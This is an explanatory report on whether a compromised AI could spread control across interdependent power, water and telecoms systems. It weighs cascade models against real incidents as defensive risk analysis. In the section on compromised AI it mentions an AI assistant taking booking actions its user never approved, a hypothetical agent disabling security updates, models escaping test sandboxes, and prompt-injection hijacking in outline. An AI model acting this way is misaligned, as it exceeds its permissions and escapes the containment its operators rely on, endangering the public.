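# How access gained by a compromised AI could spread between critical infrastructures

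## How control of one system can reach another

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm public safety or the economy, such as power, water, telecoms, health and finance. These systems depend on one another. A waterworks needs electricity, a power company needs data lines, and both need banks. They also increasingly share software, contractors and staff sign-in services. An AI system that controls one of them might use some of these links to gain control of others. Many of the links could never give it that control, so much of the work of assessing the risk is identifying the ones that could.

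In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out that grids, transport and communications networks increasingly rely on AI, which itself relies on data centres, power, water and telecoms. They also contrast the failure of an AI model at a bank, which may send a customer a needless fraud alert, with the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility, which may cut off the water supply.

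### A town water utility

Alder Falls is an invented town whose water utility has two sets of computers. One is information technology (IT), which handles email, billing and the customer database. The other is operational technology (OT), which controls the water supply. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. At Alder Falls, the OT is mostly programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers wired directly to equipment. One PLC reads the level in the water tower and starts a pump when the level drops. Operators can monitor the PLCs and change their settings from a control-room screen.

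To change a setting, an operator presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof of identity. Some systems also trust other systems. The billing server, for instance, admits anyone who has signed in through the town's sign-in service, without a second check. The utility has put a barrier between the office and the plant that lets only a few kinds of traffic through. Dividing a network and restricting traffic between its parts is called segmentation.

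The utility also has outside links. It buys electricity from a regional grid, and a mobile network carries readings from a distant pumping station. A contractor in another city maintains the PLCs over a remote connection and does the same for forty other utilities. Since last year, an AI agent (a program built on a language model that can use software tools and act on its own) has drawn up the maintenance schedule. A coupling is any link through which the state of one system affects another, and Alder Falls has dozens of them.

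### Four kinds of dependency

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) provides the usual way to sort links between infrastructures. It defines a dependency as a one-way link, in which the state of one infrastructure influences another, and an interdependency as a link that runs both ways, and it describes four classes.

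Two infrastructures are physically interdependent if each needs the material output of the other, as a railway and a coal-fired power station do. Alder Falls has a one-way physical dependency on the grid, which powers its pumps. A cyber interdependency exists where the state of an infrastructure depends on information sent through the information infrastructure, as the control room depends on readings from the pumping station.

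Infrastructures are geographically interdependent when their location exposes them to the same damage. Rinaldi and colleagues describe a power line and a fibre-optic cable slung under the same bridge. Neither affects the other, but damage to the bridge can break both. Logical interdependency covers any mechanism that is not physical, cyber or geographic. *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* (Petit and Lewis, 2016) attributes it to human decisions, mostly by management. For example, there is a logical dependency if the manager at Alder Falls puts off replacing some old PLCs because the power company has raised its prices. The classes overlap, and a single pair of infrastructures may have links of several kinds.

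Emergency planners still use the scheme. The Virginia Department of Emergency Management, for example, teaches the same four categories, citing a 2024 federal planning framework. The scheme works well for identifying what a system needs to keep running, but its cyber class is too coarse to show who can give a system orders. A tank reading, a command to open a valve and a contractor's password all fall into that class because they are all information sent over a network. It therefore groups a false reading, which can mislead an operator, with a password that may give whoever holds it control of the plant.

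The literature review *SoK: How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) also argues that AI adds coupling in the software layer, for example when several operators rely on the same AI model, and that traditional risk models do not fully capture this coupling.

### Failure, access and shared weakness

Trouble in one place can become trouble in many places through three different patterns.

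When failure spreads, one system stops working and others that need it stop too, without anyone gaining control of them. For example, if a storm brings down the regional grid, the pumps at Alder Falls stop, but nobody has accessed the utility's computers, and pumping resumes once the electricity is back.

Access spreads when someone uses control of one system to gain control of another. For example, an intruder who controls the PLC contractor's computers signs in to Alder Falls over the contractor's remote connection. The water keeps flowing, but the intruder can now change the pump settings.

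A shared weakness is a flaw or exposed product that many systems have in common, so an intruder can enter each one separately. Alder Falls and thirty other towns have left the same model of PLC reachable from the internet. An intruder enters all thirty-one towns' systems directly from the internet, without going through one to reach another.

These need different defences. Closing the contractor's connection would leave the thirty-one PLCs exposed. Fixing the PLCs would do little against an intruder who has the contractor's password, and a backup generator would not help with either problem.

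Attacks that spread from one utility to another can look the same from outside as separate attacks on a weakness the utilities share, so evidence of one can be mistaken for evidence of the other. *How hackers attack municipal water systems* (Akoto, 2026) reports that in July 2026 hackers tried to break into at least 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota over two days, after which Michigan and five other states reported similar attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counted more than 100 targeted systems that were exposed to the internet and responded with guidance on reducing exposure, according to *CISA: Over 100 Internet-Exposed Water Systems Targeted in July Cyberattacks* (Kovacs, 2026). This suggests a shared weakness rather than spread between utilities, because attackers who can reach each utility from the internet don't need to go through another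 one first.

Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, reported that some utilities issued boil-water notices and switched to manual operation, taking their systems offline. Operators may switch to manual operation as a precaution, so the number of utilities that did so is also a poor estimate of the number that intruders controlled.

An intruder can also gain access to a system without causing it to fail. In June 2026, an Iran-linked group claimed to have hacked Cal Water, a large Californian utility, while the company reported no disruption to service, according to ABC30's *Iran-linked group claims it hacked CA water utility serving the Central Valley* (2026). The claim was still under investigation at the time, but both statements could be true.

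Research on "cascades" describes how failures spread between infrastructures, which can also be mistaken for the spread of control. In the standard definition, which CIPedia's *Cascading Failure* takes from the 2001 paper, a disruption in one infrastructure causes a component in a second to fail, which then disrupts the second. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) describes a case that fits this definition well. In Rome in 2004, a broken pipe flooded a major telecoms site. Check-in closed at Fiumicino airport, banks and post offices suffered delays, and the local power distributor lost remote monitoring and control of its network, though nobody else gained that control.

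Stergiopoulos and colleagues also cite statistics, drawn from media reports, in which cascades rarely affect infrastructures four or five steps along a chain of dependencies. Outages tend to weaken as they spread because generators, batteries and full water towers absorb them. This does not limit an intruder, because a stolen credential works as well on the fifth system as on the first, provided the fifth accepts it. Mathematical models of cascades also leave out this kind of spread. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (Ganbold, Webster and Roy, 2026), for example, uses a model that represents reduced operation and failure in power and communications equipment, but not equipment that works normally while an intruder controls it.

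### What a compromised AI changes

A compromised AI is an AI system that acts against its operator's intent, whether through its own behaviour or because someone has hijacked or stolen it.

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, drew attention to a news report that gives a small example of the first. In the report, an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had asked for a booking but had approved neither step. The Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical example that could apply to infrastructure, in which an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates because they require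 reboots.

Hijacking means an outsider steers the agent. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which the agent reads text planted in an email or document and treats it as an instruction. Theft can mean that someone copies the model and runs it elsewhere, outside the operator's restrictions. A thief may instead take only the keys or tokens that identify the agent and use them to act in its name.

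A hijacked scheduling agent at Alder Falls is already inside the utility and has whatever permissions the staff gave it, while a stolen model running on a thief's own computers must find a way in like any other outsider.

AI containment means keeping an AI system's actions within the computers, accounts and permissions that its operator gave it. A broader definition in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) mainly covers controlling who can access the model, and adds containing an agentic model as a second meaning. Only the second meaning concerns what an agent can reach once it is running.

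Containment relies on fairly ordinary controls, such as a sandbox (an isolated computing environment in which the agent is meant to stay) and limits on which files the agent can open and which network addresses it can contact. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the same prompt injection may do little inside a tight sandbox with narrow permissions, but lead to data theft or unauthorised system changes where the agent can reach many files and stored credentials. These controls have failed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) mentions internal OpenAI models that escaped their test sandbox, and a misconfigured sandbox that let one of Meta's internal models reach the internet.

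An AI has three advantages over a human intruder. It works quickly and without rest, it can run in as many copies as the available computers can support, and a single model can combine expertise in office networks, cloud services and pump controllers, which few people have. Speed matters most where defenders count on having time. Thapa and colleagues note that physical failures tend to spread over hours, which gives operators a chance to respond, whereas problems that spread through connected software may move at the speed of automated systems.

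It is hard to say how much this matters in infrastructure because the evidence is thin. Thapa and colleagues assigned 157 of the 226 sources they retained to new attack and defence capabilities and only 23 to propagation between systems. They found the strongest support for AI that assists human attackers or works semi-autonomously, but their search ended in January 2026, so that finding has probably aged. Their conclusion that AI lowers the expertise an attack requires, but that the attacker still needs access to the target, seems likely to hold for longer. Moving from office systems to industrial ones also requires an understanding of the physical process and the particular site.

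An AI therefore needs a path and permissions, as a person does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems, and write that the privileges an operator assigns to an agent directly determine the risk it can introduce. If the scheduling agent's token opens only the work-order folder, a thousand copies of the agent with that token can open only that folder. The copies may search faster for a mistake in the segmentation, which is a real advantage, but if there is no mistake, they can't get any further. The water tower also drains at the same rate whether a person or an AI gives the order.

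### Five questions for any coupling

Links as different as a power cable and a sign-in service are hard to compare directly. The same five questions apply to both.

1. What does the coupling carry: a service, data, commands, credentials or code? Electricity is a service, and its loss can stop a pump but cannot reprogram one. Data can mislead. Commands, credentials and code can transfer control.
2. How many systems does it reach? The power cable to the Alder Falls plant reaches one utility. The contractor's remote connections reach forty-one.
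3. How fast does it act? A sign-in takes seconds, while a software update may wait weeks for someone to install it.
4. What slows or stops it? A full water tower buys time in a power cut. Against an intruder the useful obstacles are segmentation, a second check of identity, or a person who has to approve the change.
5. Has it carried access in a real incident?

The fifth question deserves the most weight. Almost any two systems look connected on a sufficiently detailed diagram, but a recorded incident shows that someone got through the defences as they really were, including any that existed only on paper. A clean record is weaker evidence, because victims do not publish every break-in and most intruders so far have been humans, with limited time and a particular target in mind. It is still convincing for the power cable, which delivers only electricity and so cannot carry access. It would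 be much less reassuring for the contractor's connection, which exists so that someone far away can change how the pumps run.

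## What interdependency models predict and what they leave out

Researchers have modelled links between infrastructures for about twenty-five years, mostly to estimate how far an outage will spread. The models measure lost service rather than control of systems, so they are useful for analysing the power cable that feeds Alder Falls but almost no use for analysing the contractor's remote connection.

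### An equation for lost output

The economist Wassily Leontief described an economy as a table of what each industry buys from the others. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted his method to estimate how much output each sector loses when something damages one of them. The result is the inoperability input-output model, which Haimes (2006), in *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, writes in one line:

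q = A∗q + c∗

- q is a list with one number for each sector, its inoperability. This is the share of planned output that the sector fails to deliver, so 0 means normal working and 1 means a complete stop.
- A∗ is a square table of dependencies. The entry in water's row and power's column gives the inoperability that water picks up for each unit of inoperability in power. If that entry is 0.5, a 10% loss of power costs water 5%.
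- c∗ is the initial shock, again with one number for each sector. It enters from outside, and the equation does not explain it.

The unknown q stands on both sides because losses feed back. Suppose that an accident directly removes 20% of power output. Power depends on telecoms at 0.1, telecoms depends on power at 0.4, and water depends on power at 0.5. These numbers are only illustrative. They give three equations:

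- power = 0.20 + 0.1 × telecoms
- telecoms = 0.4 × power
- water = 0.5 × power

Putting the second equation into the first gives power = 0.20 + 0.04 × power, so power = 0.20 / 0.96, or about 20.8%. Telecoms then loses about 8.3% and water about 10.4%. With many sectors, a computer solves the equations in matrix form, q = (I − A∗)⁻¹c∗, where I is the identity matrix.

The feedback adds only 0.8 percentage points here, because a loss that passes from power to telecoms and back shrinks to 4% of its original size. Stronger links increase the feedback sharply. If the dependency coefficients between power and telecoms were 0.8 in both directions, the same shock would reduce power output by about 56%.

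Barker and Santos, in *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model*, define c∗ more narrowly, as a fall in final demand (what households and other end users buy). A power cut begins as a loss of supply, so an analyst has to convert it into an equivalent fall in demand, which is easy to get wrong. If power's total loss is 20%, entering 20% as c∗ gives 20.8%, because the model adds the telecoms feedback to a figure that already includes it.

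The table also stays fixed, so the model doesn't account for anyone switching suppliers. *Risk Analysis in Interdependent Infrastructures* (Haimes, Santos and colleagues, 2008) adds that the results are averages over place and time. A 10.4% loss of water could mean slightly less water in every town or no water in about one town out of ten.

A dynamic version puts time back in:

q(t+1) = q(t) + K[A∗q(t) + c∗(t) − q(t)]

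K contains a resilience coefficient for each sector, which sets how fast the sector moves towards the level the static equation gives. If water's coefficient is 0.25 per hour and power stays 20.8% down, water's loss reaches 2.6% after one hour, 4.6% after two and 6.0% after three. Barker and Santos extend this version with inventories, which delay the loss, as the water tower does at Alder Falls.

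For planners who want to know which sectors to restore first, this is a reasonable tool, provided they treat the percentages as rough.

### Two networks that need each other

The input-output model represents each sector as a single number. Physicists have instead modelled individual power stations and computers, and found that coupling between them can turn a gradual decline into a sudden collapse.

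*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), later published in *Nature*, presents the best-known model. The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. A can represent power stations, and B the computers that control them. Each node in A is paired with one node in B, and each depends on the other. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster of its own network.

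When a random share of the nodes in A fails, their partners in B fail too. This breaks B into pieces, and every node outside the largest piece stops working. Their partners in A then fail, which breaks A into smaller pieces. The failures pass back and forth until either both networks are left with a common working cluster or no sizeable cluster remains.

Buldyrev and colleagues solved the model exactly for random networks in which each node has k links on average. The coupled pair survives only if the fraction of nodes left after the initial damage exceeds 2.4554/k. For a single network, the threshold is 1/k. At k = 4, the pair collapses after an initial loss of about 39% of nodes, compared with 75% for a single network.

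Coupled networks also collapse more abruptly than single ones. As damage to a single network approaches the threshold, its working cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing. In the coupled pair at k = 4, the cluster still contains about 31% of all nodes at the threshold, and with slightly more damage it disappears. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review by an overlapping group, shows the same pattern in simulations with 128,000 nodes. The cluster barely changes over many rounds of failure and then suddenly drops to zero, so an operator watching such a system would see little warning.

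A single network with a few very well-connected nodes, or hubs, withstands random damage well because the damage usually misses the hubs. Coupling reverses this familiar result in the model, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner, and it fails when the partner does.

All this requires nearly every node to depend on the other network. Havlin and colleagues report that the collapse is abrupt when 80% of nodes are dependent but gradual, as in a single network, when only 10% are. They give emergency power for communications servers as an example of how to reduce the share. Their best-known figure maps a cascade across Italy, which had a nationwide blackout in 2003. The modelled cascade starts at one power station and disables over half the system. The locations on the map are real, but the group assigned each server to the nearest power station, so the map illustrates the model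 and does little to test it.

### Coupling that protects the grid

When a power line fails, its current moves at once to other lines according to physical laws, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. This kind of model does not capture that, because it requires failures to spread from neighbour to neighbour. Besides keeping a grid's nodes working, communications also let control-centre operators see an overload and reduce supply or demand before the line trips.

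Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, whose final version came out in 2017, put both facts into a simulation. They used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links. For the communications network they copied the grid's layout and randomly rewired a tenth of its links. They then knocked out 5% of the nodes at random and varied the share of grid nodes that had a communications link, from none to all. They compared four sets of rules:

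- In a version of Buldyrev's model, nodes and links fail whenever they lose their connection to the other network.
- In the "ideal" smart grid, communications have reliable batteries and keep working through a power cut.
- In the "non-ideal" smart grid, a communications node may fail when its area loses power. If half the local load goes, the node has a 50% chance of failing.
- In the "vulnerable" smart grid, generators and loads stop at once when their communications node fails.

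Under Buldyrev's rules, every increase in coupling weakened the system, but in both the ideal and the non-ideal smart grid every increase strengthened it. Only the vulnerable version matched Buldyrev's result, and Korkali and colleagues consider that version unrealistic because engineers design grids to keep running when communications fail.

In another model, described in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), a moderate number of connections between two grids cut the chance of a large cascade in one of them by 70%, because the neighbouring grid could absorb extra load. Adding connections beyond an optimum made large cascades more likely. Korkali and colleagues found no such intermediate optimum.

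The models disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about what happens to a power station that loses its data link. Coupling tends to help if the station keeps running, but it hurts if the station stops. An operator can check on site which would happen, and the answer deserves more weight than any general claim that interdependence is dangerous or safe. I would also trust the direction of Korkali's result more than its size, because the model used an invented communications network and assumed that the control centre always chose well.

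That last assumption matters for the spread of access. In the smart-grid simulations, coupling helps because it lets a control centre give orders to more of the grid. An intruder who held the control centre could use the same links, so the amount of coupling that best protects against a storm could also be the amount that most helps an intruder. Korkali and colleagues mention in their introduction that automation may let cyberattacks reach more critical components, but their simulations contain only random failures.

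### Evidence from news reports and a simulated Phoenix

Luiijf and colleagues, in *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (2009), counted real incidents using a database of serious infrastructure failures built from news reports. A few sectors, chiefly energy and telecoms, started most of the cascades in Europe. The dependencies nearly always ran one way, and two-way links were far less common than the models would suggest. This fits poorly with Buldyrev's mechanism, which needs failures to travel in both directions.

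Journalists cover outages that the public notices, so news reports miss cascades that stop at a backup generator, which makes cascades look more common than they are. Reports may also miss technical dependencies that no spokesperson mentions, which would make cascades look rarer. An intruder who enters a second company and leaves its service running causes no outage to report, so the database can't be used to estimate how often access spreads.

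*Cascading failure propagation and perfect storms in interdependent infrastructures* (Hoff, Sparks and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed study, based on 120,000 simulations of power and water in Phoenix, Arizona. In 96% of the simulations, power failures caused no water outage. About 3.7% led to what Hoff and colleagues call large cascading failures across both systems.

Hoff's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *A Proposal for Infrastructure Adaptation and Cascading Failures for Black Swans*, describes an earlier version of the study in enough detail to check those figures. Utilities keep their network maps confidential, so the team generated artificial ones from public data. The power network has 302 transmission lines and 125 substations that serve customers. The water network has 46 booster pumps and 47,115 delivery points. Each run starts with the random failure of one to four lines. Software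 recalculates the power flows, removes any line whose load exceeds a set limit, and repeats this until no more lines fail. If a substation loses its supply, the pumps in its area stop, and a second program calculates the water pressure across the city.

In the dissertation, at least one pump lost power in 4,427 of the 120,000 runs (3.69%). This matches the later figure for large failures in both systems, so the 96% and the 3.7% are probably two ways of reporting the same result. If so, some of the failures counted as large were minor. In 996 of the 4,427 runs, fewer than forty delivery points lost any pressure. Others were serious. One pattern, which occurred 393 times, reduced pressure at 36% of delivery points and pushed 9% of them below the acceptable minimum.

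The 96% also includes all the runs in which the power network absorbed the fault. Hoff and colleagues report that 89% of runs caused no outage at any substation, so none could spread to the water system. In about a third of the remaining 11%, the outage reached a pump. For a water manager who already knows that part of the city has lost power, the relevant figure is therefore about one in three.

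Several features of the design pull the results in different directions:

- The simulated water network has no storage tanks and no backup generators, while the real one has both. This overstates the effect of short power cuts.
- Dependence runs only from power to water, so a water failure can never harm the grid.
- Hoff found that the random-number settings repeated across the twelve batches of runs. There were therefore fewer independent trials than the total suggests.
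- The initial faults are random, whereas an attacker would choose them. The share of bad outcomes says little about what a deliberate attack would do.

Recent work uses better data on faults. Ganbold and colleagues drew on nearly 1.4 million county-level records of US power outages from 2015 to 2023 and built their scenarios around places with repeated outages. In their most severe scenarios, communications equipment failed at about 2.5 times the rate of the power grid's junctions. Three regions accounted for 54% of the total weighted impact. These findings help a planner decide where to put batteries, but they reflect where bad weather causes outages, and an intruder with a working password can cause outages in any weather.

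### Loss scenarios that begin with a successful attack

Analysts have applied these models to attacks as well as accidents. *Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors. I* (Haimes, Horowitz and colleagues, 2005) mentions a companion paper on attacks against electric power and telecommunications. In Haimes's slides, the analyst enters an attack into the equation as c∗. If the analyst assumes that the attack removes 20% of power, for example, the model calculates the effects on other sectors, and the result would be the same if a storm had caused the loss.

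Insurers' scenarios work in much the same way. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes an attack on power stations in the north-eastern United States. Malware disables 50 generators and 93 million people lose power. The attack costs the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version.

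The scenario's loss estimate assumes that intruders have already entered the control systems of many separate generators, stayed there without anyone removing them, and gained enough control to damage 50 machines. The number 50 was chosen for the scenario, not calculated from how well firewalls, passwords or alert staff would stop an attack.

This method is sensible for an insurer that wants to know whether it could pay the claims after an extreme event. Lloyd's presented the scenario as improbable but technologically possible. But the scenario's cost alone doesn't measure the risk. If such an attack succeeds once in 200 years on average, a $243 billion loss works out at about $1.2 billion a year. If it succeeds once in 20,000 years, the loss is about $12 million a year. This hundredfold difference comes entirely from how often the attack succeeds, and the scenario takes its success as given.

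The same caution applies to scenarios about a compromised AI. A scenario in which an AI takes control of the grid and the water supply then fails may include a careful estimate of how a grid failure would affect water, but no evidence that an AI could take control of the grid.

### Control without lost service

If an intruder has the PLC contractor's password but has not yet changed any pump settings, every sector still delivers its planned output. c∗ is therefore zero, and so is q, just as in a healthy system. The intrusion changes the model's results only once a pump stops, by which time access has already spread.

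The available data would not support repairing this by redefining each entry of A∗ as the chance that control of one system yields control of another. Haimes and colleagues explain that the coefficients come from US Bureau of Economic Analysis records of transactions between sectors, and payments are a poor guide to who has permission to control a system. Alder Falls, for example, spends a lot on electricity and very little on its PLC contractor. In payment data the power company looks like a major dependency and the contractor barely appears, although only the contractor can reprogram the pumps.

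A related problem with the network models is that a node in Buldyrev's model fails because its partner has stopped, whereas an intruder usually needs the partner to keep running. If the mobile network at Alder Falls goes down, the distant pumping station loses its data link, and so does anyone using that link to control it. An outage can therefore spread failure and block access at the same time. Cutting a connection on purpose does the same, so defenders sometimes accept a loss of service to contain an intruder.

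Separate models cover intrusion. Haimes and colleagues describe one from their own research centre, the Network Security Risk Model, which deals with cyberattacks on the control networks of facilities that produce or distribute commodities. It traces attacks with different entry points and aims through successive stages, so an analyst can see how a new safeguard would change the risk. They also warn that an attacker could manipulate the measurements a control system relies on, and that operators would struggle to notice false values within the normal range.

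The same team needed one model for how an attacker moves through a facility and another for how the resulting loss moves through an economy. An analyst could join them by using the first to estimate c∗ for the second. That would be better than guessing c∗, but the combined model would still describe only access inside one facility followed by failure outside it. A model that followed access from one company to another would need to record which accounts each system accepts, what those accounts may do, and which products or suppliers the companies share, including any AI model that several of them use. National statistics contain none of this information, and companies have good reasons to keep it private.

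### Barriers that fail together

Even without such a model, some simple arithmetic helps. Suppose that an intruder in the office network at Alder Falls has to pass three barriers to change a pump setting: the firewall between office and plant, the login to the control-room computer, and the password on the PLC. Suppose also that each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

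0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one time in a thousand. Three mediocre barriers make one good one, and this is the usual case for defence in layers.

Now suppose that one administrator's credential opens all three. Whoever steals it walks straight through, and the separate one-in-ten figures no longer matter. If s is the chance that the intruder gets the credential, the chance of passing all three barriers becomes

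s + (1 − s) × 0.001.

If s is one in a hundred, the result is about 1.1%, eleven times the earlier figure. If s is one in ten, the result is about 10%, and the three barriers protect the utility about as well as one would. Adding a fourth barrier that accepts the same credential would hardly change either result, while giving the PLC its own credential would help much more.

Sharing between companies also makes simultaneous break-ins more likely. If each of the contractor's forty-one customers has three independent barriers, and no two customers have any in common, the chance that an intruder gets into at least one is about 4%, and a break-in at several is very unlikely. If instead a single contractor credential opens all forty-one, and an intruder has a 1% chance of stealing it, a break-in is less likely but would give the intruder control of the pumps in forty-one towns. A utility that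 looks only at its own odds would miss the risk of all forty-one being compromised together.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking one necessary step lowers the risk from that pathway, but that a claim about the overall risk must also consider other routes and shared vulnerabilities. A risk assessment that multiplies small probabilities should therefore first list what the barriers have in common, such as an administrator, a supplier or a sign-in service.

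The meaning of "one time in ten" also matters when the intruder is an AI that can keep trying. It might mean that one firewall in ten has a rule someone left open by mistake, so repeated attempts gain nothing against the other nine. Or it might mean that a busy operator wrongly approves one request in ten. If each decision is independent, ten requests then have about a 65% chance of getting at least one approval, and an AI can send ten requests very quickly. The second kind of barrier needs a limit on attempts, or an operator who becomes more suspicious after each refusal.

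## Electricity, telecoms and data centres

Almost every essential service stops within hours or days of losing electricity, and most also need a data or telephone link. At Alder Falls, these two dependencies are the power cable and the mobile connection to the distant pumping station. Recent accidents and attacks show how far disruption can spread through each dependency, and that control of one system rarely extends to the others this way.

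### The collapse of the Iberian grid

On 28 April 2025 the electricity supply failed across mainland Spain and Portugal, affecting sixty million people by the count of Pastucha (2025), in *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated for the European association of grid operators, ENTSO-E. The briefing on its conclusions, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), gives the sequence to the second:

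- 12:32:57: generators producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada.
- 12:33:16: another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz.
- 12:33:17: another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces.
- 12:33:19: the Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe.
- 12:33:21: the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect.

The collapse took 33 seconds. Voltage reached zero at 12:33:30, according to the Spanish government's inquiry, which the prime minister's office, La Moncloa, published that June.

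The immediate cause was high voltage. Lightly loaded power lines raise voltage, while generators and devices called shunt reactors can lower it. Each generator that disconnected removed some of this control and reduced the current on the lines, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected to protect themselves. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, against 420 kV in Portugal, and Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* notes that Spanish generators could already switch off at 435 or 440 kV. Operators connected the shunt reactors by hand. About 58% of the reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to add the rest.

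Automatic defences started, but engineers had designed them for a shortage of generation, which they correct by cutting off customers. The Spanish inquiry concluded that these cuts may even have raised the voltage, because they took more load off the lines. Disconnection from France worked much better, and heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the rest of the European grid separated automatically and stayed up.

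The Spanish inquiry also looked for an intruder. It found no sign of a cyberattack in the organisations it examined, or of anyone moving between their office and industrial networks. Its search went back only seven days, and some companies did not collect all their logs centrally, so it could have missed someone who had broken in months earlier and stayed quiet. It also found that some companies had not separated their office and industrial networks well enough. Still, the voltage records explain the collapse without an intruder, and nothing in either investigation suggests that anyone gained control of any system.

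### How long the buffers lasted

Other services failed at different times. In *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*, a talk to network engineers, Beck Peccoz (2025) lists trains, lifts, traffic lights and card payments among the services that stopped immediately. Mobile data lasted about two hours and calls about four.

Kehoe (2025), in *How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse*, instead measured the share of users with no signal at all. That share was under 0.5% before the blackout and passed 50% in large parts of Spain between 21:00 and 22:00. A phone can show a signal even when the network is too weak or crowded to use, which may be why Beck Peccoz's times are shorter.

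Small urban cells, which often have no room for batteries, failed within half an hour. The large masts that cover wide areas probably had four to six hours of battery, and their failure in the evening caused a second wave of losses.

Some mobile operators kept far more of their customers connected than others during the same blackout. At the worst point in Spain, Vodafone's customers were less than half as likely as Orange's to lose service. Kehoe infers from the outage curves that Vodafone had spread modest batteries over most of its sites, while Orange had concentrated larger ones at key sites. In Portugal, according to GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, MEO's customers were a quarter as likely to lose service as Vodafone's and a sixth as likely as DIGI's. Vodafone did well in one country and poorly in the other, so the difference probably lay in what each network had installed,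 which planners can change.

The core of the internet kept working better than the masts did. Hohlfeld reports in *When the Lights Went Out* that traffic at four large Iberian exchange points, where networks pass data to one another, fell by 33% to 70% within minutes and then settled at about its usual night-time level. The routers kept running on batteries and generators, but many of their usual users had no power. Hours later, diesel generators began to fail at one large data centre, which disturbed global internet routing more than the national blackout had.

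Generators need fuel, and fuel deliveries depend on grid electricity. Beck Peccoz describes filling stations that could not pump and traffic jams that kept tanker trucks from refilling. In south-eastern Spain, the log of the Ayuntamiento de Orihuela (the town council) records fuel shortages at buildings housing essential services from 14:00, less than ninety minutes into the blackout. Half an hour later the council found two filling stations with their own generators, and two vehicles to carry the fuel. The next day the government released three days of strategic oil reserves for generators, particularly at essential services such as hospitals, according to a transcript from La Moncloa (2025).

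Water supply during the 2025 blackout depended on elevation and storage. By 14:45 parts of Orihuela had no drinking water because the pumps that lift it had stopped. The Ayuntamiento de Málaga reported that the blackout halted desalination for five hours, but an emergency generator kept drinking water treatment running and the city drew on its storage tanks. The Phoenix simulations left out both buffers. The Catalan water agency has since drawn up a plan to keep water flowing for 24 hours without grid power, which would have been long enough to cover the 2025 blackout almost everywhere, according to Diari Catalunya's *ACA implements plan to guarantee water supply during future blackouts*.

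The failure also slowed internet access in Morocco, which did not lose power. Some Moroccan carriers send most of their international traffic through Spain, and when Spanish equipment lost power, popular websites took over 20% longer to load in Morocco. Kehoe found that carriers with extra cables to France or Italy were less affected.

### Restarting a grid without telephones

Portugal had its supply back at 00:22, about twelve hours after the collapse. By 04:00 every substation on the Spanish transmission grid was live, but some customers still had no power. By 07:00 Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had restored 99.95% of demand (Red Eléctrica, 2025). The links between countries, which can spread a failure, helped restore power in this case. Power from France reached a substation near the Portuguese border at about 18:30, and at 18:36 the Spanish operator began passing it on to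 Portugal.

Telecoms problems slowed the restoration of power. Several distribution companies told the Spanish inquiry that they could not operate some substations remotely even after voltage returned, so crews had to drive to them. Control centres also had difficulty talking to those crews. In at least one case, the national control centre had trouble reaching distribution companies' control centres. The inquiry lists these problems as causes of delay but does not say how long the delay was.

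In Spain's blackout, power and telecoms harmed each other, but not through the back-and-forth collapse in Buldyrev's model. The grid had already failed while most phones still worked, and the loss of phone service affected the grid only when engineers needed phones to restart it. Batteries at substations and a radio system with its own power supply would shorten a similar blackout, though they would not have prevented this one.

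### When the telephone company fails

The reverse happened in Canada on 8 July 2022, when the carrier Rogers lost the core network behind its mobile and fixed services, although its power had not been cut. The outage lasted from 4:58 that morning to 7:00 the next day and affected more than 12 million customers, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the national telecoms regulator. BIV's *CRTC posts independent report on Rogers outage, says company made necessary changes* (2024) reports that a configuration error during an upgrade flooded the core routers with data until they crashed.

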